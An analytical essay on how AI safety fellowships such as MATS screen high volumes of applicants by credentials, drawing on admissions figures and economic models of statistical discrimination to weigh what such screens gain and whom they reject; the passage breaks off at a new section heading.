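# Credential screens under high application volume in AI safety programs

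## Why programs screen before they read

An AI safety fellowship is a research program, usually two to four months long, in which people who want to reduce the risks of advanced AI carry out a project under an experienced researcher. Full-time programs typically pay a stipend and cover computing costs. Fellows leave with a paper, policy brief or similar work to show employers. The more competitive programs receive between fifteen and thirty-odd applications for every place. Reading them all closely takes time, so programs look for a quick way to shrink the pool first.

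A credential screen is a rule or habit that decides, mainly from credentials, whose application anyone reads further. A credential is a mark of past selection or achievement that a reviewer can read off a CV in seconds, such as a degree, an elite affiliation, an olympiad medal or a publication. The usual defense of these screens is that review time is scarce, credentials are quick to check, and an imperfect clue is better than none. The strength of that defense depends partly on how scarce review time really is and on what a program loses when it picks the wrong person.

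### What a place costs

MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security) runs 12-week fellowships in Berkeley and London. It is the main case here because the public record of its admissions is unusually detailed. For winter 2027, MATS offers each fellow a $19,200 stipend and $24,000 of computing, plus housing, food and travel. The Anthropic Fellows Program, run by the company behind the Claude models, costs more. It pays fellows in the US $3,850 a week for four months and budgets about $15,000 a month for computing, or roughly $125,000 per fellow in total.

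Each fellow needs a mentor as well as funding. Fellows should expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, according to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*. MATS's *Summer 2026* describes one stream (a mentor or group of mentors with a shared research agenda) that offers each fellow a weekly hour alone with a mentor and a two-hour group meeting. That program planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors, so a typical mentor would have one fellow, perhaps two. LASR Labs, a 13-week program in London, puts fellows in teams of three or four so that each supervisor can take more of them.

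In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about what the field lacks. The main shortage they named was senior people who can supervise. Even where an organization has the funding, each senior researcher can supervise only so many juniors before the quality drops, so organizations hire very selectively. John Teichman's write-up of the interviews is the best available account of why programs don't simply admit more people, but he makes clear that it is a synthesis of interview impressions, and it isn't based on measurements.

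MATS's *Summer 2025* records applications from 115 prospective mentors, and the program ran with 57. Ryan Kidd, MATS's co-executive director, writes in *AI safety undervalues founders* that mentor applications grow 2.2-fold a year and fellow applications 1.8-fold. So MATS is short of mentors it rates highly enough, and of whatever else it takes to support their fellows, rather than of people willing to mentor. The shortage of mentors therefore depends partly on whom the program decides to accept. This may not matter much to the defense of credential screens, which requires only that places be few and expensive.

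### From application to offer

MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports 1,184, 878, 1,454, 1,296 and 2,210 completed applications in five successive cohorts, ending with summer 2026. The growth is uneven and slower than Kidd's figure of 1.8-fold. If MATS ran two cohorts a year, the third of these was summer 2025, and completed applications grew about 1.5-fold over the following year. Kidd's figure may cover other years or include unfinished applications.

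These counts come from MATS (2026), a larger analysis of MATS selection published on the web as 31 short analyses and dated May 10, 2026. It has no named author and no sign of outside review, and no public statement by MATS appears to confirm it. Its author warns against relying on findings from a single cohort and lists several bugs and data problems. The aggregate counts are probably sound, though, because the analysis agrees with MATS's official pages where the two overlap. The cohort size matches, and the 4–7% selection rate that MATS gives applicants in *How to get into MATS* fits the analysis's figure for summer 2026.

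Before summer 2026 each stream reviewed its own applicants. That summer MATS centralized the early steps. At Stage 1, applicants described their background, experience and motivation and chose research tracks, and a large language model turned away those who clearly fell below a minimum bar. At Stage 2, a language model graded the remaining applications against rubrics, and for the large empirical track MATS combined the grades into one composite score. Those who got through then applied to particular streams, whose mentors set work tests, held interviews and ranked the people they wanted. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the numbers, after removing seven duplicate applications:

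| Point in the process | Applicants | Share of all |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed Stage 1 | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached review by streams (Stage 3) | 804 | 36.5% |
| Got a work test, interview or ranking from a stream | 519 | 23.6% |
| Appeared on a stream's ranking | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

The other 63 people on the rankings went on a waitlist. The analysis's table shows 804 people advancing to Stage 3, but its summary gives "the top ~600". The 600 most likely refers to the empirical track, which sent 638 people to Stage 3 and is the only track with a published formula for the composite. Either way, most of the cuts came in the early steps, which removed about 1,400 people before any mentor looked at an application. Roughly one in six of those who remained got an offer.

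The process has since changed again. For winter 2027, the general application includes a 20-minute reasoning test. Applicants to the empirical track then take one or two standardized assessments, and the final matching uses rankings from both mentors and applicants.

Other programs publish less. When Pivotal advertised the June to August 2026 cohort of its nine-week London fellowship, it said its acceptance rate was typically around 3% and that similar programs accepted 1–5%. For a cohort of about 25 fellows, a 3% rate implies about 830 applications. Pivotal's *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* gives a slightly higher estimate and reports growth from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025. Pivotal guesses that acceptance rates across the field have stayed about level for two years because capacity grew along with interest. MATS's figures are roughly consistent with this, at 6.7%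 in summer 2025 (98 fellows from 1,454 applications) and 5.7% a year later.

SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, is easier to get into. It is part-time and remote, and its spring 2026 round offered more than 130 projects. SPAR's *Advice for applying* reports that in fall 2025 it accepted 13% of people who applied to one or two projects, 20% of those who applied to three to five, and 33% of those who applied to six to ten. One applicant, yeedrag (2025), in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, put the overall rate for a recent round at around 18%. That average covers projects with very different demand, from five applications for the least popular to 249 for the most popular. The mentor of the most popular project faces the same reading problem as MATS, on a smaller scale and perhaps alone.

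### The hours involved

Suppose a full review, in which a person reads the whole application, takes 20 minutes. That is not generous, given that the applicant yeedrag spent 22 hours on the MATS application, 13 of them on questions for particular streams. At that rate, reviewing 2,200 applications takes about 733 hours and reviewing 600 takes 200, so a first screen that cuts the pool from 2,200 to 600 saves about 533 hours, or a little over 13 weeks of one person's full-time work.

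The short review period makes this worse. Applications for summer 2026 closed on January 18, and MATS (2026) promised first-stage results by the end of the month. To read every application in those two weeks, MATS would have needed about nine full-time readers, or eighteen if it wanted two independent opinions on each.

Still, 733 hours is not an absurd amount for a program of this size. If 120 fellows each get one hour a week from a mentor for 12 weeks, the mentors give 1,440 hours, so reading every application properly would take about half the minimum time that MATS already spends on mentoring. A program could decide that choosing the fellows deserves that much. But it probably can't get those hours from the mentors, who know best what a promising researcher in their area looks like and have the least time to read applications. It could more easily pay staff to read them, at least in principle.

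The total also depends heavily on the 20 minutes per application. At five minutes each, a reader can get through all 2,200 in about 183 hours, slightly less than the 200 hours needed to review 600 in full. So a program with 200 hours has at least two options. It can read every application quickly, or review about a quarter of them in full. The second option requires some way of choosing that quarter, and programs use credentials to do this.

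### Three ways a credential can count

The simplest credential screen is a formal degree requirement, which lets people without the degree see that they are ineligible before they spend time applying. MATS, the Anthropic Fellows Program, Pivotal and SPAR list no degree requirement in their published criteria. MATS requires applicants to be 18 by the start of the program and welcomes "all backgrounds and levels of experience". In its call for winter 2027, MATS says it "explicitly looks for talent that traditional pipelines might overlook". Pivotal's past fellows include first-semester undergraduates, and SPAR is open to students as well as professionals.

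Anthropic's fellowship advertisement is slightly unclear about whether applicants need a degree. Anthropic offers the fellowship to promising technical people "regardless of previous experience" and requires only fluent Python, full-time availability, and the right to work in the US, UK or Canada. Further down, the advertisement asks for a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience. That line appears under policies for full-time roles, which Anthropic tells fellowship applicants to disregard, although its note mentions only visas and location. An applicant without a degree could misread the line as applying to the fellowship, but even then equivalent experience would be enough.

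Credentials can also earn points in a score, which lets an applicant without a doctorate or a paper make up the difference elsewhere. MATS's composite for the empirical track gave half its weight to research skills, 35% to technical execution and 15% to soft skills. None of these is a credential, but a grader looking for research skills in a written application will naturally find publications among the evidence, and the selection analysis recommends keeping a review prompt on "publication record". MATS lists publications, along with blog posts and open-source projects, as things that help an applicant. The published formula doesn't show how much a degree or a well-known university moved the score in 2026.

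Reviewers may also have an unstated preference for famous universities, opening those CVs first or reading them more charitably, perhaps without noticing. Eligibility rules can't prevent this, and programs leave plenty of room for it. SPAR's mentors choose by their own criteria, and MATS's mentors rank whom they like, though that isn't evidence that they favor elite names. There is better evidence that MATS expects applicants to have done research. The host of The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* reports, when introducing an interview with Kidd, that some tangible research output is in practice a requirement there, while fellows vary widely in age and formal credentials. If that's right, the program is flexible about degrees but fairly strict about track record. A blog post or a code repository may satisfy the expectation, so it isn't purely a credential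 screen, but it works much like one for someone who has had no chance to do research.

Criticism of degree requirements would therefore barely apply to these programs. The case for their less explicit credential screens is worth examining.

### The case for screening on credentials

A comment on the essay *On elitism in EA* makes the core of this case about effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and overlaps heavily with AI safety. The essay is undated, but it calls Sam Bankman-Fried a success, so it presumably predates the collapse of his exchange in November 2022. It argues for favoring elite backgrounds in senior hires but not in junior ones, partly because entry-level jobs give people from other backgrounds a chance to gain experience. The commenter, addressed there as Linch, argues the reverse. He says that senior candidates have had years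 to prove themselves, so an employer can look at what they have done. A candidate for a summer research internship has hardly any record, so he thinks it makes sense to give more weight to an elite university, which "did an okay job of filtering your candidates for competency".

That is a good argument, and fellowship applicants are more like interns than senior hires. But it doesn't include application volume or mentors, which the reconstruction below adds.

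A program has a fixed number of reading hours and places. If it can't read every application properly, it has to choose which ones to read, and choosing without any information is a lottery. A credential gives the program, in a few seconds of reading, the result of hours of assessment by an admissions office, an olympiad jury or a panel of peer reviewers. If people with the credential do even slightly better research on average, reading their applications first will put more good researchers in front of the reviewers than chance would. A bad admission also takes up a mentor for a whole program, whereas rejecting a good applicant does the program much less harm, because another good applicant will take the place. Someone can defend screening on these grounds without believing that Oxford measures research talent well or that talented people are rare elsewhere.

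The claim about mentors has some support in MATS's interviews, where interviewees said organizations are extremely selective because they can't risk hiring mistakes while supervision is so scarce. But they were talking mostly about jobs. A fellowship lasts three months and exists partly so that employers can watch people work before hiring them. Admitting the wrong fellow does less harm than hiring the wrong employee, and a program that never did so would arguably be too cautious.

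The claim that another good applicant will take the place also looks right. SPAR tells applicants that mentors often have more strong candidates than openings and that the gap between accepted and rejected applicants can be small. *Industrializing a small field* cites a stronger claim by Boyd Kane, that fellowships reject over 95% of *qualified* applicants because mentoring doesn't scale. This is nearly true at MATS if "qualified" means clearing the minimum bar, since about 94% of the 1,991 people who cleared it got no offer. Among the 804 who reached the streams, 84% got no offer. Either way, the program will fill its places whatever it does at the first screen, so it has little reason to notice the people it wrongly turned away, even though they lose out, and so does the field if it needed them.

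Credential screens also assume that credentials are informative. In the same comment thread, someone from Rethink Priorities, a research organization, replied that after perhaps 10,000 applicants for over 50 positions, they had noticed no correlation between elite background and success on test tasks or in the job. A colleague doubted this and asked for data, which the organization doesn't collect. A quick count then showed that 13 of 41 research and executive staff (32%) had attended a top-25 university, compared with 22% who had attended a top-20 university in a 2019 survey of effective altruists. The commenter conceded that this might undercut the point. The comparison doesn't settle much, because neither group is the applicant pool, but the exchange does illustrate how readily people in a position to know rely on impressions. Employers at large don't seem to be waiting for the field to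 settle the question. Angelo (2026) reports in *‘Employers are increasingly turning to degree and GPA’ in hiring* that recruiters are going back to top colleges.

Even if the defense's premises hold, including the weak correlation, it shows only that a credential screen beats choosing applicants at random. It barely addresses people who would have done excellent work but lack the credential, and a full review can't rescue them because the screen has already removed them. It also doesn't compare credentials with other things a program could check in a minute or two. This leaves open which errors a credential screen accepts, who bears them, and whether an equally quick check would do better.

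## What a credential adds to a reviewer's estimate

A reviewer who prefers an applicant with a credential is judging that person partly by the average or spread of a group they belong to, because individual information is noisy. Economists call this statistical discrimination. *The statistical theory of racism and sexism* (Phelps, 1972) proposed the standard model, and *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets* (Aigner and Cain, 1977) restated it and disputed some of its conclusions. Both papers try to explain why employers pay Black and white workers, or men and women, differently. The algebra works for any group a reviewer can recognize, including people with a doctorate or an olympiad medal.

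### How much a credential should count

A reviewer wants to know an applicant's true quality, q, but sees only a score, s, which equals q plus random error. The score could be a grade for a written application or a mark on a test. If quality and error both follow a normal distribution, the best estimate for someone in group g is

estimate = γs + (1 − γ)μ_g

Here μ_g is the group's average quality, and γ is the score's reliability. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in quality, Var(q) / (Var(q) + Var(error)). If the score contains no error, γ is 1 and the reviewer can ignore the group. If the score is pure noise, γ is 0 and the reviewer estimates everyone in the group at the group's average. For values in between, the reviewer moves each score toward that average, because a very high score is usually partly luck.

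Suppose a program measures quality in standard deviations, with the average applicant close to zero. Credential holders average 0.3 and everyone else averages −0.1. One applicant from each group scores 1.5.

| Reliability of the score (γ) | Estimate with the credential | Estimate without it | Score needed without it to draw level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (nobody has read anything) | 0.30 | −0.10 | No score is enough |
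| 0.4 | 0.78 | 0.54 | 2.1 |
| 0.8 | 1.26 | 1.18 | 1.6 |

A credential deserves less weight when the reviewer has better information about the individual. To get the same estimate as an applicant with the credential, an applicant without it has to score much higher if the score is fairly unreliable, but only 0.1 higher if it is reliable.

A program that uses credentials to decide whose application to read is in the top row. Favoring applicants with the credential is rational, since their estimate is 0.3, compared with −0.1 for those without it, and the program knows nothing else. But the credential matters so much partly because the program has chosen not to look at anything else. If a five-minute read gave a score with a reliability of 0.4, the gap between the two estimates would fall from 0.40 to 0.24.

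Even with the full gap, the two groups overlap a lot. If quality within each group has a standard deviation of 1 and the program picks one person from each at random, the person without the credential is better about 39% of the time. If both scored 1.5 on the test with a reliability of 0.4, this rises to 41%.

The formula also assumes that the score doesn't already include a bonus for the credential. Aigner and Cain point out that a constant bias for or against one group does no lasting harm, because an employer who knows about it can subtract it. A reviewer who doesn't know about the bonus will count the credential twice. In the example, if readers have unconsciously given the credential holder an extra 0.6, the corrected score is 0.9 and the corrected estimate is 0.54, the same as the other applicant's, so any further preference for the holder is a mistake. MATS could count publications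 twice if a grader gave points for them under "research skills" and a mentor then favored published applicants when ranking.

### Where the strong applicants are

A program mostly cares about the people at the top of each group, so group averages are only part of what it needs to know. Suppose 440 of 2,200 applicants hold the credential, and 10% of them are strong, compared with 4% of the other 1,760. Then there are 44 strong applicants with the credential and about 70 without it.

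So a credential holder is two and a half times as likely to be strong, but about three in five of the strong applicants don't have the credential. Defenders and critics of the screen can each cite one of these figures without disagreeing about the facts. The first figure is relevant when a program is deciding which application to open next, but the second matters more when it is deciding whether to ignore applicants without the credential.

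These percentages are invented, but they fit the earlier example quite well. If 10% of holders clear the bar for "strong" and the group averages differ by 0.4 standard deviations, then 4.6% of people without the credential clear it. The credential becomes more informative as the bar rises. At 2.5 standard deviations above the overall average, holders are about three times as likely to qualify, and roughly six of them do, compared with eight people from the much larger group without the credential.

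The size of each group matters as much as its share of strong applicants. If only 0.5% of the applicants without the credential were strong, a program might reasonably decide that the search wasn't worthwhile for about nine people. At 4%, ignoring them is a serious loss for a program with 120 places, like MATS. Reading only the 440 credential holders would turn up at most 44 strong people, more than the 23 or so in a random 440 applications, but at least 76 places would be left for people who aren't strong. Another strong applicant will replace each one the program rejects only if there are more strong applicants than places and the program reads their applications.

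### When reviewers understand one group better

A credential can also matter when the two groups are equally good on average. Reviewers who studied at a handful of universities know which courses there are hard and whose references are informative. They may not know how to judge a degree from an unfamiliar university or a self-taught engineer's code. The groups then differ in γ, not in μ_g. Such differences occur in real measures. Aigner and Cain cite evidence that the SAT, the American college admissions test, predicted college grades less reliably for Black students than for white students.

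Suppose both groups average zero, but scores have a reliability of 0.8 for the familiar group and 0.4 for the unfamiliar one. A score of 1.5 leads to an estimate of 1.2 for a familiar applicant and 0.6 for an unfamiliar one. A score of −1.5 leads to estimates of −1.2 and −0.6. The lower reliability therefore lowers estimates for unfamiliar applicants with above-average scores and raises them for those with below-average scores, and these effects cancel out across the group. An employer who paid everyone their estimated worth would pay both groups the same on average. For this reason, Aigner and Cain denied that Phelps had described economic discrimination.

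A fellowship can't adjust pay in this way, because it offers a fixed stipend or nothing. Aigner and Cain also consider employers who hire only above a certain bar. In that case the unfamiliar group does lose out, because its advantage is among people with low scores, whom nobody hires. They thought this version suited college admissions better than the labor market, and fellowship admissions look much more like college admissions.

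High application volume makes the loss larger. Take two groups of the same size, with the same average and spread of quality and the reliabilities above, and admit whoever has the highest estimates:

- If the program accepts half of all applicants, the groups get equal numbers of places.
- If it accepts about 6%, it takes 9% of the familiar group and 3% of the unfamiliar one, so three-quarters of the places go to familiar applicants.
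- If it accepts 1%, familiar applicants get more than nine places in ten.

No reviewer in this example is prejudiced or mistaken about either group. Cornell and Welch (1996), in *Culture, Information, and Screening Discrimination*, reach the same conclusion about employers who hire the best prospect from a large pool. If employers judge people from their own background more accurately, the applicant they rank first will probably share that background, even when everyone knows the groups are equally good.

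*Diversity in the Workplace* (Morgan and Vardy, 2009) models employers who interview candidates one at a time until they find someone good enough. Selective employers again end up with too few people from the group with noisier signals. Cheaper firing reduces the problem, presumably because employers can then take a chance on someone they are unsure about. That's encouraging for fellowships, which end after a few months. In the same model, more expensive interviews also help the group with noisier signals, probably because employers settle for someone sooner.

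Expensive interviews can have a much worse effect if employers choose whom to interview by group. Suppose half the people in each group would be worth 1 to a program and the other half −1. A full review of a familiar applicant is always right, so the program gains 1 half the time and otherwise rejects the applicant and loses nothing. That makes the review worth 0.5 on average. A review of an unfamiliar applicant is right only 70% of the time. Half of these applicants look good after review, and admitting one of them is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average, so the review is worth 0.2. If each review costs 0.3, the program will review every familiar applicant and no unfamiliar ones, even though the groups are equally talented.

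*Statistical Discrimination and Statistical Informativeness* (Escudé, Onuchic and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this. If two groups are equally skilled and interviews have any positive cost, every employer who declines to interview the better-understood group also declines to interview the other, and some employers interview only the better-understood group. Lowering the cost changes which employers exclude people but leaves the same group at a disadvantage.

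It isn't always possible to say which group reviewers understand better, though, because they can have different information about two groups without having more about either. Chambers and Echenique (2018), in *A Characterization of "Phelpsian" Statistical Discrimination*, give an example with three equally common types of worker and two tasks. The first type is worth 1 at the first task and nothing at the second. The second and third types are useful only at the second task, where they are worth 0.5 and 3. In group A, the employer can identify the first type but can't tell the second from the third. In group B, the employer can identify the third type but can't tell the first from the second. Workers in group A are worth 1.5 on average and those in group B about 1.33, even though both groups contain the same mix of skills.

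Escudé and colleagues show that in cases like this, some employers will favor one group and some the other. An applicant whose record means little to an academic reviewer may be easy for an engineering team to assess. This is a reason for the field to have programs that review people in different ways rather than all copying the same process.

### When uncertainty is a reason to read further

Bovens (2016), in *Selection under uncertainty*, argues that shortlisting the people with the highest estimates can be a mistake. In his example, six candidates compete for three places on a shortlist. Three are certain to be 8s. Each of the others has a 20% chance of being a 7, a 70% chance of being an 8 and a 10% chance of being a 9, for an average of 7.9. Closer examination then reveals the true quality of everyone on the shortlist, and the best candidate is hired. Shortlisting the three certain candidates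 produces a hire worth 8, while shortlisting the three uncertain ones produces a hire worth 8.26 on average, because one of them might turn out to be a 9.

The same thing can happen with the earlier numbers. Both groups average zero, quality has a standard deviation of 1, and reliability is 0.8 for familiar applicants and 0.4 for unfamiliar ones. Two applicants score 1.5. Their estimates are 1.2 and 0.6, but much more doubt remains about the unfamiliar one, which changes the chance that each is above a high bar:

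| True quality above | Share of all applicants | Chance for the familiar applicant | Chance for the unfamiliar applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 25% | 12% |
| 2.0 | 2.3% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| 2.5 | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.7% |

If the program wants anyone in the top 7%, about the share MATS admits, it should read the familiar applicant first. If it wants someone in the top 2%, the order hardly matters. If it wants someone in the top 0.6%, the unfamiliar applicant is nearly four times as promising, despite an estimate half as high. Extra uncertainty therefore helps an applicant only when the bar is extremely high, probably higher than most fellowships set for an ordinary place. A program that expects most of its impact to come from a few exceptional researchers might still want to read more applications from unfamiliar candidates.

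The argument depends on the full review clearing up the doubt. Mulligan, in *Uncertainty in Hiring Does Not Justify Affirmative Action*, objects that employers never know anyone's quality for certain, before or after an interview. He also notes that a sensible employer who shortlisted the three uncertain candidates and found three 7s would go back and hire one of the 8s, which raises the average slightly to 8.27. This correction is fair and, if anything, strengthens the case for shortlisting uncertain candidates. His point about remaining doubt is more serious, because if reviewers find an unfamiliar applicant as hard to judge after 20 minutes as after two, the extra reading achieves little and the applicant is back in the situation that Escudé and colleagues describe.

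Whether uncertainty should count for or against an applicant therefore depends largely on what the full review involves. A closer look at the same CV by the same sort of reviewer probably won't resolve much of the uncertainty. Bovens's argument becomes much stronger if the applicant has to do some work that reviewers can judge equally well for everyone.

Mulligan also separates noise in the scores from a real difference in the spread of quality, which has the opposite effect on applicants with high scores. Applicants without a credential may be a more varied group, since no admissions office has removed the weaker ones. The first example had averages of 0.3 and −0.1 and a reliability of 0.4, which implies an error variance of 1.5 if quality has a variance of 1. If the variance of quality doubles among applicants without the credential, the reliability of their scores rises to 0.57, because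 a high score is then more likely to reflect real quality. A score of 1.5 then produces an estimate of 0.81 for the applicant without the credential, compared with 0.78 for the holder.

So when two applicants have the same score, the one from the group with the lower average can still have the better estimate. Mulligan warns that the effect reverses for people below the average. Nobody seems to have measured whether applicants without credentials vary more in this field, so the example is a reason to check but doesn't justify reversing the preference for credentials.

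### When reviewers have the averages wrong

All of this assumes that reviewers know the group averages. Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019), in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, point out that people can apply the formula correctly to false beliefs. They reviewed economics papers on discrimination from 1990 to 2018 and found that fewer than 7% considered this possibility in their analysis.

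They also ran a hiring experiment. Participants acting as employers saw 20 profiles of people who had answered a set of questions, and named the most they would pay to hire each one. The profiles gave country, gender, age and irrelevant details such as favorite drinks, but nothing about performance. Employers offered Americans less than Indians. They believed the Americans had done much worse, although the two groups had done equally well. After employers learned the true averages, their offers on ten more profiles shifted in the direction the facts supported. Most of the gap in the first offers came from this mistaken belief rather than from a dislike of Americans.

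Bohren and colleagues describe an employer who is right about two groups in general but doesn't realize that the applicants from one of them are unusually good. Fellowship reviewers could easily make a similar mistake, because someone without a degree who applies for an AI safety research fellowship has probably already done a lot of work alone and isn't typical of people without degrees. The μ_g in the formula should therefore be the average among the applicants a reviewer is choosing between. If an earlier step has removed the weakest applicants, even the average of everyone who applied will be too low.

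Suppose the reviewer thinks applicants without the credential average −0.5, when the truth is −0.1. At a reliability of 0.4, a score of 1.5 gives an estimate of 0.30 instead of 0.54, and the applicant needs 2.7 to match the credential holder. At a reliability of 0.8, the same false belief lowers the estimate only from 1.18 to 1.10. The reviewer multiplies any error about the group by 1 − γ, so more reliable information about individuals reduces the effect of false beliefs about their group. A screen that uses only credentials does not reduce it.

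Aigner and Cain doubted that such mistakes would last, except where every employer makes the same one. An employer who overrates one group will overpay its members and lose business to competitors who make smaller mistakes. This argument from competition is weak for fellowships, which don't go bankrupt when they reject the wrong people. Bohren and colleagues add that false beliefs can persist where decision-makers get little or no feedback, and a program that rejects applicants on their credentials never finds out how they would have done.

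*Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (Onuchic, 2023), a survey of the economic theory, describes a more hopeful result from a model by Bardhi, Guo and Strulovici. In the model, a firm starts with whichever of two almost equal workers looks slightly better. If the firm learns mainly from successes, its opinion of the first worker drops the longer it goes without seeing one, and it soon tries the second. If it learns mainly from failures, the first worker can keep the job just by avoiding them, and the second may never get a chance. Onuchic gives scientific research as an example of work where firms learn mainly from successes. But the firm in the model switches workers as soon as its opinion changes, whereas a fellowship may wait years to find out whether its fellows did important research, so the correction would be slow and would require somebody to keep track of what fellows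 went on to do.

This model assumes a gap in research performance between applicants with and without a credential, and shows what follows from it. Finding out how well credentials actually predict performance would take data. Expecting a gap may also help create it, if people stop preparing for programs that they expect to reject them.

### The objection from fairness

An applicant can still have grounds for complaint when the reviewer's estimates are accurate on average for each group. If two applicants both have a true quality of exactly 2 and reliability is 0.4, the one with the credential will get an estimate of 0.98 on average and the one without it will get 0.74. The second applicant's estimate is lower because people without the credential are weaker on average.

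Aigner and Cain quote several writers who considered it discriminatory to treat a person as an average member of their group. The economist Lester Thurow defined statistical discrimination as judging someone by the average characteristics of their group rather than their own. Francine Blau and Carol Jusenius said such treatment is discrimination even if the average is right.

The best reply also comes from Aigner and Cain, who ask whether a test score is really a person's "own" characteristic or whether it too places them in a group, everyone with that score. A reviewer who trusts a score of 1.5 is relying on how other people with that score turned out. If generalizing from groups always wrongs people, then every exam and reference letter wrongs them too. Ignoring the credential doesn't remove the unfairness either. If the reviewer gave both applicants the same estimate for the same score,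 credential holders would on average turn out better than their estimates, and they could complain that this was unfair.

I don't see a good answer to that if the objection is to generalizing as such. But one can still complain about how little the reviewer did to find out more. If the reviewer uses a credential to help interpret an application, the applicant can overcome the group average with a good enough score, but if the reviewer uses it to avoid opening the application, nothing the applicant writes makes any difference. How serious this complaint is depends on how much work it would take to look. It's reasonable to ask for a few minutes' attention to each application when places are so expensive, though not for a two-hour interview with each of 2,200 people.

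Screening on credentials is also easier to defend than screening on race or sex, the subjects of the original models, because people usually have to earn credentials, though they don't all get the same chance to. Aigner and Cain accept that unequal schooling can be a form of discrimination, but they say it happens before people enter the labor market and don't blame the employer who responds to the result. They add that paying people what they are expected to produce isn't necessarily good social policy. Onuchic cites Tilcsik's (2021) argument that learning about statistical discrimination can itself make people more comfortable with stereotyping. Aigner and Cain's answer may satisfy an employer who only wants the work done, but it's less satisfactory for a program like MATS that wants to find overlooked talent, since overlooked people are the most likely to lack the credential.

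## What a cheap first screen gains and whom it rejects

The formula for a single applicant shows how much weight a credential deserves, but a program has to choose among thousands of people with a fixed number of places and review hours. A small model can show what a credential screen gains under those limits and how many strong applicants it rejects. The model's size is similar to that of MATS, but it is only an illustration because nobody has published the correlations it needs for a fellowship.

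### A model with 600 reviews

Suppose 2,200 people apply for 120 places, and the program has time for 600 full reviews of 20 minutes each. True quality follows a normal distribution, on a scale of standard deviations above or below the average applicant. A measure's validity is its correlation with later research performance, which the model treats as the same thing as quality. The full review has a validity of 0.5 and the credential has a validity of 0.2. (Reliability in the earlier formula is the square of validity, so these are reliabilities of 0.25 and 0.04.)

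The credential here is a score that ranks every applicant, such as a tally of degrees, medals and papers. Its errors are independent of the review's, so an applicant whose score overstates their ability is no more likely than anyone else to be overrated in the review.

If a program uses one measure to choose the top share p of a group, the people it chooses will be better than the group's average by

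mean quality gained = validity × φ(z) / p

Here p is the selection ratio, z is the cut-off that a share p of a normal distribution exceeds, and φ(z) is the height of the normal curve at z. φ(z)/p is the average score of the people chosen. The formula multiplies it by the validity because someone who scores one standard deviation above average on a review with a validity of 0.5 is on average half a standard deviation better than the group.

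If the program reviews 600 applications chosen at random and admits the 120 that score highest, then p is 0.2, z is 0.84 and φ(z) is 0.28. The people admitted have an average score of 1.40 and an average quality of 0.70. If the program reviews every application, p falls to 0.055, the average score rises to 2.03 and the average quality rises to 1.01.

With a credential screen, the formula applies twice, first to the screen and then to the full review. The 600 people with the best credentials are 27% of the pool and average 1.22 on the credential, which makes them 0.24 better than the average applicant. Full review then adds slightly less than 0.70, because those who passed the screen vary slightly less than the whole pool, bringing the total to 0.93.

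| | 600 chosen at random, then reviewed | 600 chosen by credential, then reviewed | All 2,200 reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean quality of those admitted | 0.70 | 0.93 | 1.01 |
| Best 120 applicants: rejected unread | 87 (73%) | 70 (58%) | 0 |
| Best 120 applicants: admitted | 19 | 27 | 30 |
| Admitted, but below the applicants' average | 26 | 18 | 15 |
| Hours of full review | 200 | 200 | 733 |

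These figures are easy to check by simulation. Each run draws a quality value for each of 2,200 applicants, adds enough noise to produce a credential score and a review score with the right correlations, and applies each rule. The results are then averaged over a few thousand runs.

The strongest argument for a credential screen is how much it improves selection for the reading time it takes. A credential with a validity of 0.2 accounts for only 4% of the variation in quality, but using it to choose which applications to read gives the program more than 70% of the gain that reading every application would bring over reading a random shortlist, in 27% of the time. The program admits more of the best applicants and fewer weak ones than it would from a random shortlist.

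### Why most of the best applicants go unread

The same screen turns away 70 of the best 120 applicants without anyone reading what they wrote. It could still be the best use of 200 hours, because the group with weaker credentials is again much larger. About 8.4% of the 600 people with the best credentials are in the true top 120, compared with 4.4% of the other 1,600.

About 16% of the 1,600 unread applicants, or about 250 people, would have met the review bar that 120 of the 600 shortlisted applicants (20%) met. These 250 people average 0.66 in true quality, compared with 0.93 for the people admitted, because the credential contains some information that the review misses. That difference counts in favor of the screen, but 0.66 is still well above the average applicant, and the program has no basis for telling any of the 250 that their application wasn't good enough.

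The 58% figure can also make reading every application seem more helpful than it would be. In this model, full review admits only 30 of the best 120 applicants, compared with 27 under the credential screen. A review with a validity of 0.5 makes many mistakes, and applicants need a higher score to get in when all 2,200 compete for the same places. Most of the 70 strong applicants whom the screen rejects unread would also have been rejected after a 20-minute review.

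That conclusion depends heavily on the review being mediocre. If full review revealed everyone's true quality, a program that read every application would admit all of the best 120 applicants, while the credential screen would still reject 70 of them before review. The average quality of those admitted would be 1.62 with the credential screen, 1.40 with a random shortlist and 2.03 with every application read, so the screen would achieve only about a third of the gain from reading everyone. A credential screen therefore does the most harm at a program that is good at judging the applications it reads. A program that has put a lot of effort into its work tests and interviews has more reason than others to worry about who reaches them.

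Whom a screen rejects also depends on how the program handles noise in its scores. Suppose it shortlists 27% of all applicants in the earlier example. If it ranks applicants by its best estimate of each person's quality, it takes 31% of the familiar group and 24% of the unfamiliar one. If it ranks them by raw score instead, the figures swap, because the unfamiliar group's noisier scores are more often extreme and some unfamiliar applicants reach the shortlist by luck.

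In *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance*, Emelianov, Gast and colleagues (2020) show that a program that ranks by raw scores and accepts fewer than half of all candidates takes too few from the group with the more precise scores. If the groups are equally good and the program selects in one step, taking the same share of each group always raises the average quality of those selected. If the program first makes a shortlist and then learns the shortlisted candidates' true quality, equal shares on the shortlist still raise average quality when the list is only slightly longer than the number of places or includes a large part of the pool. For shortlists between those lengths, equal shares can lower average quality, but by much less than they raise it in the other cases.

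A fellowship could shortlist equal shares of applicants from familiar and unfamiliar universities without estimating how noisy each group's scores are. But the result assumes that the two groups are equally good, so it doesn't apply when a credential predicts quality.

### Changing the assumptions

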